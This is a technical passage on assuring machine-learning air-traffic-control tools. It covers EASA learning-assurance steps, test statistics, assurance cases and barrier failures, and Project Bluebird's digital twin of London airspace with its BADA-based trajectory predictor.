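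Before training, the developers choose the type of model, the results they will accept and the loss function, which is the formula for the error that training is meant to reduce. A careless formula can undo the earlier work. If it measures only how far a proposed heading is from the recorded one, an error of 10 degrees towards the other aircraft counts the same as 10 degrees away from it. The developers then train candidates, compare them on the validation set and repeat until one performs well enough.

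The developers next run the chosen model on the test set. EASA warns that if the model fails and they change the data or the settings, they may need a new test set, since they have adjusted their work to the old one. A test set can be hard to replace when it contains most of the available records of some rare situation. The developers also vary the inputs slightly, try cases at the edges of the operational design domain and beyond it, and search for inputs that would mislead the model.

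A model that has passed these checks can still change when it is installed. Engineers freeze the network, convert it to another format and often simplify its arithmetic so that it runs fast enough. Suppose the network scores a left turn at 0.5003 and a right turn at 0.5001. Rounded to three decimals, the scores are equal, and the installed tool may propose the right turn where the tested tool chose the left. EASA expects any optimisation that alters behaviour to go back to the learning stage. The engineers then run the same test set on the operational machine, explain any differences in the results and test the component with its real radar and flight-plan connections.

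The last check is whether the data and tests covered the whole domain, including every pair of conditions. Ten conditions, each divided into five ranges, give 1,125 pairs of ranges, which is a manageable number to test. Covering all ten conditions at once would take almost ten million combinations. Testing by pairs is a reasonable compromise, but it can miss rare coincidences of three or more conditions.

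### What MLEAP found

Several of these steps call for methods that may not exist yet. EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out which methods work. *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) describes trials on three aviation tasks: transcribing controllers' speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and reproducing the decision tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

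Data completeness proved hard to measure. The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that affect it, and none of the tools they tested could isolate even a few of them. The tools helped to organise an expert's judgement but could not replace it, and they gave nothing useful on speech data.

Realistic data may also contain too few rare cases. If poor radar coverage affects one conflict in 1,000, a representative sample of 100,000 conflicts contains about 100 examples, perhaps too few to learn from. Adding simulated examples helps the network, but the data then overstate how often the situation occurs. Developers can reduce this problem by adding the simulated examples to the training data and keeping a separate test set with realistic frequencies. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) offers some help with the earlier step of describing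 the domain. For an airborne collision-avoidance system, its method produced a more detailed description than earlier attempts had.

Generalisation is the ability to perform as well on new cases as on those seen in development. Theory can put a limit on the gap between the two error rates. One limit that EASA quotes depends on the number of training examples N and on the model's capacity d, a measure of how many different patterns it could fit. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than

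√[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

For a million examples, a capacity of 10,000 and 95% confidence, the formula limits the gap between the error rates in development and in service to 23 percentage points. A network with a 1% error rate in development could then have a 24% error rate in service and still be within the limit. Large networks have capacities in the millions, which makes the limit too high to be useful.

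Galibert and colleagues found much the same in practice. Some limits were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures that developers use as signs of good generalisation even moved in the wrong direction.

A large test set gives a much better estimate of the error rate because its statistics don't depend on the size of the network. With 100,000 independent test cases, the measured error rate is within about 0.4 percentage points of the true one, at 95% confidence. That is good enough for a traffic forecast. But for a tool that helps to separate aircraft, 0.4 points is four cases in a thousand, and it matters a great deal which cases those are. The MLEAP researchers likewise say that developers of a model that is 95% accurate need to know how the other 5% of cases are distributed. If a clearance tool's errors all occur when two climbing aircraft cross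 at the busiest hour, its average accuracy is misleading.

The project also examined stability, which for EASA means steady behaviour under ordinary variations in the input, and robustness, which concerns adverse conditions. Mathematical methods can sometimes prove that no small change to a given input will alter the output, but most such proofs apply only near that input. An engineer might prove that the proposal for one traffic picture stays the same if every aircraft moves by a tenth of a mile, but that proof would not cover a different traffic picture.

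Stability is an awkward requirement for a clearance tool, because the tool's proposal has to change somewhere between traffic that requires a left turn and traffic that requires a right turn. Proving that the proposal ensures separation on both sides of that change would be more useful, but this requires a model of how the aircraft will fly as well as a model of the network.

### An assurance case for the clearance tool

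Developers still have to build a safety argument from the test results of the W-shaped process. An assurance case sets out that argument in a form others can inspect, and the UK CAA recommends using one. Many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that uses a different shape for each type of statement.

Keane and colleagues, who are writing an assurance case for Bluebird's digital twin, describe the parts of such a case. A goal claim at the top states what the case is meant to establish, and the context defines its terms. A strategy explains how the argument divides the goal into smaller claims, and evidence supports those claims. Assumptions are statements the argument relies on without proving, while justifications explain choices such as why the developers used a particular measure.

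A short case for the advisory tool might look like this. All its figures are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | With the tool in use, controllers fail to ensure separation no more often than they do today. |
| Context | One en route sector, flight levels 250 to 350; one frozen version of the model; the tool recommends and the controller decides. "Today" means the rate that instructors found when they reviewed recordings from the sector. |
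| Strategy | Consider each way in which the tool could make matters worse: bad proposals, late proposals, use outside its domain, and controllers who stop checking. |
| Claim 1 | Fewer than one displayed proposal in 10,000 fails to ensure separation. |
| Evidence 1 | A test on 30,000 conflicts, from weeks that the developers did not use in training, produced no failure. |
| Claim 2 | Every proposal appears within five seconds or not at all. |
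| Evidence 2 | Timing tests on the installed system at the heaviest permitted traffic. |
| Claim 3 | The tool withdraws its proposals when a measurable condition leaves the domain. |
| Evidence 3 | Tests with old radar data, a fifteenth aircraft and winds above 120 knots. |
| Claim 4 | Controllers reject nearly all the bad proposals that they see. |
| Evidence 4 | Simulator sessions in which instructors hide bad proposals among good ones. |
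| Assumption 1 | Next year's traffic resembles the traffic in the test. |
| Assumption 2 | Controllers enter nearly every clearance in the system. |
| Justification | The goal counts failures to ensure separation because losses of separation are too rare to compare. |

Writing the case out this way makes its weaknesses easier to find. Evidence 1 requires a verdict on each of 30,000 proposals. At two minutes each, an instructor would need 1,000 hours, so the developers will probably use a program instead. That program needs a trajectory predictor, and the case has to include reasons to trust that predictor. A more serious weakness is that all four claims could be true and the goal still false, because controllers who get used to the tool may become worse at spotting conflicts for which it proposes nothing. The case needs a fifth claim about those conflicts, with its own evidence.

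Developers can use AMLAS, a published method, to structure an assurance argument for a supervised-learning component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. The paper's worked example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without hitting anything, which is very different from managing a sector full of aircraft. Bluebird also has a case study for one of its reinforcement-learning agents, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, but its goal is explainability, not safety.

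### How many hours without an event are enough?

The figure of 30,000 conflicts in Evidence 1 comes from a statistical rule. If dangerous events occur at random with a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). When r is 3/n, this chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. A tester who has seen no event in n hours can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. The same rule works for separate cases, so 30,000 conflicts without a failure support a failure rate below one in 10,000.

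For rarer events, the hours of operation needed quickly become impractical. Suppose a provider's own safety criteria allowed no more than one loss of separation caused by the tool in ten million hours of sector operation. Showing that the tool meets this target would take 30 million hours without an event, or more than 5,000 years for a sector open 16 hours a day.

Simulation shortens testing, but strict targets can still take years to demonstrate. If 1,000 simulators run in parallel, each 50 times faster than real time, they produce 50,000 simulated hours every hour and reach the required 30 million in 25 days. For a target of once in a billion hours, the same machines would need almost seven years.

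The 25-day estimate also holds only if no event occurs. If one does, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours. If the developers retrain the model to remove the fault, they have a new model and must start again from zero. They also have to report every attempt, because a model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If they test twenty such models, they can expect one to pass.

The simulated hours also repeat the same traffic. Ten years of records for one sector contain about 3,650 days, so filling 30 million hours at 16 hours a day requires replaying each day roughly 500 times. Each replay varies only what the simulator was built to vary, such as rates of climb, while the traffic pattern stays the same. The rule counts these as 30 million independent hours, but they provide less evidence than that many independent hours would.

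Most seriously, the result covers only what the simulator represents. Suppose that once in 100,000 hours a controller forgets to enter a clearance at a moment when it matters, and that the tool's proposal then leads to a loss of separation half the time. The tool would cause one loss in 200,000 hours, 50 times the target. If the simulated controllers never forget, none of these losses will appear in the 30 million simulated hours, and running the simulator for longer will not help. Someone has to think of the hazard and add it to the simulator, or find it by watching real operations.

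### Barriers that fail together

The usual remedy is to require less reliability from the learned component and put other barriers behind it. Suppose 3,000 hours of testing support a rate below one dangerous proposal in 1,000 hours. If two further barriers each miss one such proposal in 100, and their misses are unrelated, the rate of dangerous proposals that pass both barriers is below one in ten million hours. The target that needed 30 million hours of testing now seems achievable in a few months.

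That result assumes the failures are unrelated. Suppose one dangerous proposal in 50 has a cause that also defeats both barriers, such as a wrong wind forecast that all three use. These cases alone occur once in 50,000 hours, which is 200 times the target rate. Making the barriers more reliable in other situations would hardly change the total. The total depends mostly on how often the barriers fail together, which is also the hardest number to measure.

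NATS had a failure of this kind on 28 August 2023, in software with no learned component. Its flight-plan processing system received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, in which two waypoints thousands of miles apart had the same name. The software used the wrong one as the point where the flight would leave UK airspace and could not interpret the resulting route. It shut itself down to avoid passing false data to controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds. With only a few hours of stored plans left, controllers sharply restricted traffic to keep aircraft apart. The disruption affected hundreds of thousands of passengers.

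The backup would have protected well against a broken computer, but not against an error in the program. A long record of success had not ruled out such an error. NATS stated that the system had handled more than 15 million flight plans in about five years. By the 3/n rule, 15 million plans without a failure support a failure rate below one in five million. At three million plans a year, that still allows a failure every 20 months.

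Two networks with different designs are not independent barriers if engineers trained both on the same records, because neither has been trained on situations missing from those records. A check that uses written rules and different inputs is a better second barrier for a learned component.

Two safety nets already back up the controller. The conflict alert at a control centre extrapolates radar tracks a minute or two ahead and warns of an imminent loss of separation. The collision-avoidance system in the cockpit acts later, when less than a minute remains before a possible collision.

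How much credit other safeguards deserve in the safety argument depends on the hazard. If a controller has forgotten to enter a clearance, a basic conflict alert still works, because it follows where the aircraft are actually going. If an aircraft transmits a wrong altitude, that error can mislead the tool, the alert and the other aircraft's collision-avoidance system. Collision avoidance usually acts after separation has been lost, so it can count towards a target for collisions but not one for losses of separation. Even for collisions, relying on it to justify a weaker tool would conflict with the international procedures for air traffic services, under which controllers are to separate aircraft as if the airborne system did not exist.

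Barriers can also interfere with each other. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, killing 71 people. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert at the control centre in Zurich. The controller noticed the danger late and told one crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system was telling them to climb. They followed the controller and descended, but the other aircraft was also descending, as its own system had instructed. A calculation that multiplied the failure rates of the controller and the airborne system would have missed this interference, since each gave an instruction that might have worked alone.

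Developers can justify taking credit for a barrier if they show that it detects the particular failure, from inputs that the failure has not corrupted, and early enough for someone to act. They should measure how often it succeeds against that failure, because its overall record may come from easier cases. Human barriers need the same treatment. Neogi and colleagues write that aircraft safety analysts have to state how they expect the crew to respond, and that crews do not always react as designers anticipate. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked the industry's standards committees to address this problem.

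### Do assurance cases work?

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of assurance cases, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Hazard analysis is a healthier task because analysts look for ways the system could cause harm.

A British accident gives some support to her argument. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. He nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and clearer and giving the people who operate the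 equipment more involvement.

Other defenders have changed the method to address the objection about bias. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want authors to record "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false, and to answer each one or admit that it stands. For the clearance tool, one defeater of Claim 1 would be that the program judging the proposals uses the same trajectory predictor as the tool. Recording and answering defeaters makes authors do some of what Leveson asks for. It can't ensure that they think of the defeater that matters, so they still need a reviewer with no stake in the answer.

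Critics also point to the lack of controlled studies showing that systems with assurance cases have fewer accidents. Defenders usually reply that conventional software standards lack such studies too. This is true but only partly convincing, because conventional aviation software has decades of service history, while learned components that help to separate aircraft have almost none. Confidence in their safety therefore has to depend more on the assurance case and on the regulator who reviews it. EASA's suggested questions for regulators include what expertise they need and which evidence they can review themselves. If nobody at the authority can tell whether 30,000 test conflicts were really independent, a well-presented case could make a weak tool look better than it is.

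## Building a digital twin of an airspace

Much of the evidence about an agent that issues clearances has to come from simulated traffic, so the assurance case can be no better than the simulator. Bluebird's digital twin simulates the airspace of the London Area Control Centre between flight levels 195 and 660. The twin's learned component mainly models how each aircraft climbs or descends after a clearance, which is the hardest thing to reproduce.

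### The records and their faults

The radar tracks in the twin's archive of 20 million flights come from ARTAS, a EUROCONTROL tracking system that merges returns from several kinds of radar with the positions that aircraft broadcast. ARTAS updates each aircraft's position, altitude, heading and speed about every six seconds, during which a jet flying 8 nautical miles a minute covers 0.8 nautical miles. Some tracks include the level the pilot selected in the cockpit, which engineers can compare with the level the controller gave. NATS's own systems add flight plans, clearances, coordinations and a log of which sectors were merged. Sector boundaries and waypoints change over the years, so the twin loads the version that applied on the day of the traffic.

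For past traffic, the twin can hold two versions of the weather. One is the Met Office forecast that controllers had at the time, issued every three hours. The other is a reanalysis, an hourly estimate that meteorologists compute afterwards from observations and a weather model. Agents can read the forecast, but the software hides from them the "true" wind that the simulated aircraft fly in. Reading it would give an agent an advantage that no controller has.

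Some errors in the records hardly matter to controllers but make a simulation inaccurate. Keane and colleagues describe a common one, where the operational system logs "descend when ready" as "descend now". A simulated aircraft would then descend at once, although the real one stayed level for several more minutes. Bluebird's engineers use radar data to measure how long the pilot waited, then correct the label. Radio recordings would give more direct evidence, but there are millions of them, too many to listen to. Another error occurs when two flights are mistakenly given the same callsign. Their combined track seems to jump at impossible speed, and a crude filter would delete both valid flights.

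### Sectors, clearances and a simulated pilot

The twin represents the 32 basic sectors as interlocking blocks and can merge them as the centre does. Each aircraft has a physical state (position, altitude, heading and speed) along with its flight plan, the clearances in force and the sector that controls it. A person or an agent can give an aircraft eleven kinds of clearance, which Pepper and colleagues modelled on those in common use at the centre.

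| Purpose | Clearances |
|---|---|
| Direction | Fly direct to a waypoint; fly a given heading; turn left or right by a number of degrees; keep the present heading |
| Level | Climb or descend now; descend now to be level by a waypoint; descend when ready to be level by a waypoint |
| Speed and rate | Change calibrated airspeed; change Mach number; change the rate of climb or descent |
| Transfer | Contact the next sector's frequency |

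A small program simulates the pilot. It receives the clearance, waits for a realistic time and then changes the aircraft's target. If an agent clears BAW123 to flight level 290, the aircraft starts to climb only after this delay. Developers can also make the simulated pilot misunderstand the clearance, so that BAW123 heads for flight level 390 and the agent has to notice the error.

### Mixing replayed and simulated traffic

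In full replay, every aircraft follows its recorded track and no clearance has any effect. In full simulation, the software generates all the movements. The twin can also send recorded clearances to simulated aircraft, so engineers can check the trajectory predictor by comparing each simulated flight with the real one.

To train or test an agent, users usually simulate one or more sectors and replay the rest. The aircraft AEU666 then follows its recorded track until control passes to the simulated sector. From that point, the software simulates its motion and the agent can direct it. AEU666 stays simulated until it leaves the airspace, even after the agent transfers it to a replayed sector.

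This arrangement gives the agent real traffic with its real timing, but replayed aircraft can't react. If the agent sends AEU666 into the next sector three minutes later than the human controller did, the recorded aircraft there will still follow clearances that suited AEU666's original path, and one of them may fly straight through it. A real controller would have moved one of the two. The agent also can't negotiate a change to a coordination with a replayed sector. Users can simulate the neighbouring sectors too and put people or other agents in charge of them, but this takes more staff or computing time. Otherwise, they have to decide which events outside the agent's sector should count against the agent.

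### The energy balance in BADA

Predicting an aircraft's path usually starts with the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), an aircraft performance model that EUROCONTROL has maintained since the early 1990s with help from manufacturers and operators (Nuić and Mouillet, *BADA aircraft performance data for ATC systems*, 2023). According to workshop slides published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, BADA covers 339 aircraft types and 95% of European traffic.

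BADA treats an aircraft as a mass to which the engines add energy and from which drag removes it. Whatever is left over can lift the aircraft or make it faster:

(Thr − D) · V = m · g · dh/dt + m · V · dV/dt

Thr is thrust, D is drag, V is true airspeed (speed through the surrounding air), m is mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, h is altitude and t is time. The rate of climb is dh/dt, which is negative in a descent, and dV/dt is the acceleration. The left side is the spare power. The first term on the right is the power that goes into height, and the second is the power that goes into speed.

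Jets normally climb at a constant calibrated airspeed, which is roughly the speed on the cockpit instrument. Higher up they switch to a constant Mach number, the ratio of true airspeed to the speed of sound. Either rule fixes how V changes with altitude, so BADA can give the rate of climb directly:

dh/dt = [(T − ΔT) / T] · [(Thr − D) · V / (m · g)] · f(M)

T is the air temperature in a standard atmosphere, and ΔT is a correction for warmer or colder days. Bluebird's climb and descent studies generally set ΔT to zero, which makes the first factor 1. M is the Mach number, and f(M) is the energy share factor, which describes how the spare power divides between height and speed, with f(M) = 1 / (1 + (V/g) · dV/dh).

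A 65-tonne Boeing 737-800 flying at 430 knots (221 metres a second) with 30,000 newtons more thrust than drag would climb at about 2,050 feet a minute if all the spare power went into gaining height. At constant calibrated airspeed (CAS), true airspeed rises as the air gets thinner, so acceleration takes about a fifth of the power and the jet climbs at about 1,640 feet a minute. After the switch to constant Mach, true airspeed falls slightly with altitude because sound travels more slowly in colder air. The energy from this slowing adds to the climb, so with the same spare thrust the jet would climb at about 2,200 feet a minute. The climb rate therefore increases abruptly at the switch, which engineers call the CAS-Mach transition.

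### Why one trajectory misleads

BADA always produces the same trajectory for a given set of inputs, but controllers don't know some of those inputs. For instance, airlines may treat an aircraft's mass as commercially sensitive and do not routinely share it. If the 737 is 10% heavier than the standard value, it climbs at least 9% more slowly, and the extra drag slows its climb further.

BAW123 climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, so its 5,000-foot climb past AEU666 takes two and a half minutes. A jet that climbs at 1,600 feet a minute and starts 30 seconds late needs more than three and a half minutes for the same climb. An agent trained only on the first jet could learn that three minutes are enough, pass every test in the same simulator, and then lose separation when it handles the second. Operational tools often add a cautious margin to a single prediction, but a margin wide enough for the slowest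 climber wastes airspace on all the others.

The simplest remedy would be to vary the mass at random. Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2025) report in *Probabilistic Simulation of Aircraft Descent via a Hybrid Physics-Data Approach* that adjusting the mass works well for climbs but not for descents. They ran BADA across the full range of masses for the 737-800 and compared the results with 41,011 recorded descents. The real descents varied more than mass could explain, because airline and airspace procedures also affect how an aircraft descends.

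### Learning corrections for climbs

Bluebird's predictor keeps the BADA equations but replaces some of their inputs with curves learned from radar. Pepper and Thomas (2023) first applied the method to climbs in *Learning Generative Models for Climbing Aircraft from Radar Data*. They took the rate of climb from radar, used BADA's standard values for mass and speed, and solved the equation for thrust.

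The result is an "effective thrust" that compensates for errors in the other inputs. Suppose again that the 737 is 10% heavier than the standard 65 tonnes and climbs 9% more slowly. Using the standard mass, the equation gives about 27,300 newtons of spare thrust instead of 30,000. The engines are no weaker than usual, but a simulated 65-tonne aircraft with this thrust will climb as the real one does.

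Pepper and Thomas's data came from 707,236 flights in the summer of 2019. They selected climbs from level 150 to level 325 and calculated the effective thrust at 100 altitudes, which gave one curve per flight. They then used functional principal component analysis, a method that describes each curve as an average plus a few standard shapes:

Thr(h) = μ(h) + w₁ · φ₁(h) + w₂ · φ₂(h) + … + wₙ · φₙ(h)

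The average curve for the aircraft type is μ(h). The shapes φ₁ to φₙ are the same for all flights of that type, while the weights w₁ to wₙ belong to one flight. φ₁ is the shape that accounts for the most variation between flights, φ₂ is the shape that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The shapes are orthonormal, meaning that the product of two different shapes integrates to 0 over the altitude range and the square of each integrates to 1, so no shape repeats what another describes. Two to four shapes were typically enough, so a few weights can represent a curve with 100 points.

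The recorded flights also show how the weights vary. Pepper and Thomas fitted a normal distribution to them. The software can draw new weights from this distribution, build a new thrust curve and solve the BADA equation for a climb that no aircraft has flown. If the average thrust at level 260 is 68,000 newtons and the drag is 38,000, a draw that lowers the thrust to 64,000 reduces the excess thrust from 30,000 to 26,000 newtons and the climb rate from about 1,640 to about 1,420 feet a minute.

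The twin can draw the weights once, when the aircraft appears, so a slow climber stays slow. If it drew new ones at every radar update, fast and slow moments would mostly cancel out and nearly every climb would be close to average.

The same model can also make a single best prediction from the average curve, a setting Bluebird calls mean mode. An agent can plan with this prediction while the twin flies the aircraft on a different, randomly drawn trajectory, much as a controller plans for a typical climb and then watches a real one. Pepper and Thomas also found a quick way to calculate the highest and lowest plausible thrust at each altitude. Running BADA once with each extreme gives the edges of a band that should contain about 95% of climbs, so there is no need to draw thousands of samples.

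### Descents and cruise

Pilots aim to descend with the engines idling, so Hodgkin and colleagues left thrust unchanged and solved the equation for drag. They also learned a curve for calibrated airspeed, since a descending aircraft can exchange height for speed. The software draws the weights for both curves together, because some combinations of drag and speed are common and others never occur.

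Their data covered 116,066 descents by thirteen aircraft types, from airliners to small turboprops. The researchers excluded the part of each descent below flight level 150, where arrival routes impose their own speed limits and turns, and each route would probably need its own model. Many recorded descents covered only part of the remaining altitude range, so the researchers wrote an algorithm to fill in the missing part of each curve instead of discarding these flights.

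A randomly drawn curve can still describe performance that is impossible for the aircraft. The software therefore rejects any curve that goes more than 5% below the lowest or above the highest value in the training data at that altitude, and draws again. It rejected about 7% of draws for most aircraft types, but 15% for the Dash 8, a turboprop. For cruise, the twin simply picks each aircraft's speed at random, according to how often each speed occurs in the records.

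### Physics or data

A neural network trained directly on recorded tracks could fit almost any climb or descent. It could also generate a track in which an airliner climbs halfway through its descent, particularly in conditions unlike its training data. The BADA equations and the rejection step largely prevent such errors, but restricting climbs and descents to a few smooth shapes also excludes some real behaviour.

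Hodgkin and colleagues kept enough shapes to account for 80% of the variation between flights. Many real Dash 8 descents consist of a gentle straight segment followed by a steeper one, while the generated descents are smooth curves. Some real 737s also descend slowly at first and then at the usual rate, and the model does not reproduce these descents. A safety test needs to include them, because an aircraft that stays high for longer than expected may still be at a level that the controller has assigned to another aircraft.

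The choice of probability distribution matters too. The distribution of speeds for descending 737s has two peaks. If half the pilots flew at about 250 knots and half at about 290, a single normal distribution would produce many aircraft at 270 knots, a speed hardly any of them flew. A mixture of several normal distributions can reproduce both peaks. Hodgkin and colleagues also tried normalising flows, which use neural networks to transform a simple distribution into a more complicated one. These gave the closest match for most aircraft types but seemed to overfit those with few recorded flights.

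Two Bluebird papers that appeared in January 2026 differ on which distribution the twin uses. Keane and colleagues describe a single multivariate normal distribution, while Pepper and colleagues describe mixtures. The difference may only reflect two versions of the software, but an assurance case has to state which version its evidence covers.

Another limitation is the predictor's training period, which Keane and colleagues give as July to September 2019, although the twin's archive goes back to 2016. Those months contain little winter weather and none of the later changes in airline procedures. *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* (2026) describes a version of the predictor for climbs that accounts for weather. It fits the thrust and speed curves to separate portions of a climb, so the corrections no longer have to describe the whole climb.

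### Speed or detail

The twin runs at about 10 times real speed when it simulates the whole centre, 50 times for a single sector and up to 200 times for the simplest scenarios. The aircraft follow the same rules of motion at every speed, so faster runs include less traffic and airspace but simulate each flight just as realistically. An agent that needs 10,000 hours of practice would take about six weeks on one copy of the twin with the whole centre, eight days with one sector and two days with the simplest scenarios. This favours training in small, simple settings, where an agent meets fewer of the complications it will face later.

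A faster predictor would ease this trade-off. Hodgkin and colleagues needed about five milliseconds on a laptop to generate one descent, and most of that went on solving the BADA equation. Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti (2026), in *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace*, replaced the equation with a much simpler rule:

x(next) = A · x(now) + b

Here x holds the aircraft's altitude and true airspeed. The four numbers in the table A and the two in the pair b are fitted to a BADA trajectory or a recorded flight. Applying the rule once moves the aircraft forward by six seconds. On average, the rule ran 6.7 times faster than a Python version of BADA.

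The error from the simplification depends on the aircraft. For an Airbus A320 in climb, the typical difference from BADA was about 30 feet. For the PC-12, a small turboprop, it exceeded 1,500 feet in the lower part of the descent, because that aircraft's thrust in BADA changes abruptly near flight level 230 and a single linear rule can't reproduce the change. That difference is larger than the vertical separation minimum, so the average speed gain doesn't justify using the rule for every aircraft type.

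The fast rule also makes it practical to adapt predictions to an individual aircraft. A controller who has watched BAW123 climb slowly for two minutes expects it to continue that way, whereas the twin's current predictor starts from what is typical of the aircraft type. The new method, a particle filter, starts with many candidate rules taken from past flights and uses each one to predict the next radar position. The software gives more weight to candidates that predict well, then resamples the set, copying good candidates and dropping poor ones. The filter's estimates of the time to the top of the climb were 46% better than the best benchmark model's. In January 2026 the filter was still research and not yet part of the twin.

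### Recorded or live data

Recorded traffic is easier to work with than live traffic because engineers can repair it afterwards. They can correct a mislabelled "descend now" instruction by checking what the aircraft did next, but in live operation that has not happened yet. Reanalysed weather data is not available in time, so a live twin must use the forecast. The live feed also uses different formats from the archive, and the software must process it quickly and steadily.

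NATS has given the project a live feed, but Keane and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the twin's ability to use it, which shadow trials depend on, was still under development. They plan to check the feed against the archive for the same period and to raise a warning if the data arrive too late.

### What the twin leaves out

The twin does not support holding patterns (the loops that aircraft fly while they wait) or conditional clearances, such as an instruction to fly at 220 knots from 12 miles before a waypoint. It also treats "this speed or greater" and "this speed or less" as exact speeds. If a controller tells the leading aircraft of a pair to fly at 280 knots or greater and the one behind to fly at 280 knots or less, the gap between them will probably grow in real traffic but stay roughly the same in the twin. An agent trained in the twin could therefore never learn this common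 and efficient way to keep a queue of aircraft apart.

The twin simplifies the busy lower airspace around London's airports and has no holding patterns, so it can reproduce little of how congestion there affects the en route sectors above, for example when arriving aircraft have to wait. It also leaves out military and police aircraft except where they affect civil traffic. Radio failures, cabin decompressions and intruding aircraft have to be set up by hand. The descent model's training data exclude descents in which the controller had imposed a speed, a rate or a level to reach by a certain point. The twin accepts clearances with these restrictions, but the evidence for how realistically its aircraft descend comes from descents without them.

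### Other simulators and twins

Researchers without access to NATS data often use BlueSky, an open simulator from Delft University of Technology that Hoekstra and Ellerbroek (2016) presented in *BlueSky ATC Simulator Project*. BlueSky's data on navigation and aircraft performance need no licence. Users can choose between BADA and OpenAP, a free alternative whose makers estimated aircraft performance from the positions that aircraft broadcast. Hoekstra (2025) describes OpenAP as similar in structure to BADA, with a focus on performance limits. Those limits describe what a 737 can do, but not how pilots usually fly one over southern England. Bluebird started with BlueSky, and early Project BlueBird documentation describes an interface that connected agents to it.

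NASA's twin covers the whole US national airspace. Like Bluebird's, it can combine historical or live traffic with simulated aircraft and run in real time or faster, according to Lauderdale and Windhorst. They present it as a tool for developing new concepts from first idea to field evaluation. *ATM Twin* (Mesquida Masana and Balland, 2024) describes a twin in Singapore by the manufacturer Thales. It copies the traffic management system, meaning the software and data services that a control centre runs on, rather than the airspace. Developers can use it to test whether a new tool works with the centre's systems. To test whether the tool's clearances keep aircraft apart, they also need a realistic model of how the aircraft respond.

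Project Bluebird has released *BluebirdATC*, an open version of its digital twin with artificial sectors, a radar display and software for training agents. The project had planned to leave out proprietary and licensed components, which would include both BADA and the NATS traffic records. Outsiders can use the open version to build an agent and compare it with others, but they would still need NATS's data and a BADA licence to repeat Bluebird's tests on London traffic.

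## Checking that the digital twin is accurate enough

NATS already uses a version of Bluebird's twin outside research, to help it choose trainee controllers. Applicants can access it from anywhere. The simulated aircraft in a recruitment test have to behave plausibly, but it hardly matters if a 737 descends 10% faster than a real one.

In a test of an AI agent, the same error could hide a loss of separation. A 5,000-foot descent takes 17 seconds longer at 1,800 feet a minute than at 2,000, and in that time a crossing aircraft flies more than 2 nautical miles.

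In their assurance case, Keane and colleagues argue only that the digital twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing AI agents. They leave safety to a later case. If controllers relied on the twin in live operations, the team would want stricter thresholds and a deliberate search for ways it can fail.

### Accuracy, fidelity and calibration

Accuracy is how closely the twin matches recorded data, measured, for example, by the distance between a simulated aircraft and its radar track. Fidelity is how realistically the twin represents the airspace. It depends on whether the twin includes everything relevant in enough detail, and whether its aircraft move in physically possible ways. A twin could place every aircraft within a tenth of a mile of its true position and still have low fidelity because the simulation leaves out holding patterns.

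The twin's uncertainty estimates are calibrated if they match real outcomes. For example, about 95% of real descents should fall inside a range that the twin predicts will contain 95% of them. An agent trained with ranges that are too narrow will learn to leave too little room between aircraft, even if the middle of each range is right.

### The four strands of the case

The assurance case has four strands, and each checks one stage against the stage before it.

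| Strand | What the engineers compare | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Prepared records with the real traffic | A "descend when ready" clearance labelled "descend now" |
| Virtual environment | The replay with the prepared records | An aircraft missing from the replay |
| Trajectory predictor | Simulated flights with the replay | A 737 that descends too quickly |
| Connection to AI agents | What the agent receives with the state of the twin | A radar update that arrives late or twice |

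Checking in this order helps engineers locate a fault. If a simulated BAW123 starts its descent a minute early, they first check whether the record of its clearance is right, then whether the twin loaded it correctly. They attribute the error to the predictor only if both checks pass.

For the data strand, the engineers must show that the records cover the conditions in which the twin will work. They can divide the range of each condition into intervals, creating a grid of boxes, and count the flights in each box. Alternatively, they can group similar flights and draw a boundary around each group. During a shadow trial, the twin could then warn the agent whenever live traffic falls outside every boundary.

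The virtual environment includes a check on the wind that the twin assumes. In a replay, the twin takes an aircraft's ground speed from radar, removes the effect of the wind and calculates what the airspeed indicator should show. Many aircraft transmit the actual reading. If the twin assumes a tailwind of 50 knots when the real one is 40, its figure for speed through the air will be 10 knots too low, and the mismatch with the transmitted reading will reveal the error. This strand of work also covers invented traffic, including scenarios written by a language model.

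Keane and colleagues want separate evidence of the predictor's accuracy for each aircraft type and each kind of manoeuvre. They measure errors along the track, across it and vertically, both over the six seconds between radar updates and from one clearance to the next. The short interval is good for finding software faults but does little to show whether predictions are accurate enough for planning, because a descent rate that is wrong by 500 feet a minute produces an error of only 50 feet in six seconds.

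The last strand requires every message to reach the agent complete, correctly timestamped, and ideally within one radar update. It also covers how the twin scores an agent and displays its plans.

Small errors can pass individual checks and still add up. A clearance time that is five seconds off, a slightly wrong wind and a slightly fast descent may each be acceptable alone, so the case would also benefit from a direct comparison of simulated flights with the original radar data.

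Keane and colleagues describe their assurance case for the twin as work in progress and a map of the evidence the project still has to produce. They do not claim to have assured the twin. They have filled in some parts of the case, with the most detail on the descent of the Boeing 737-800.

### How well the twin predicts a 737's descent

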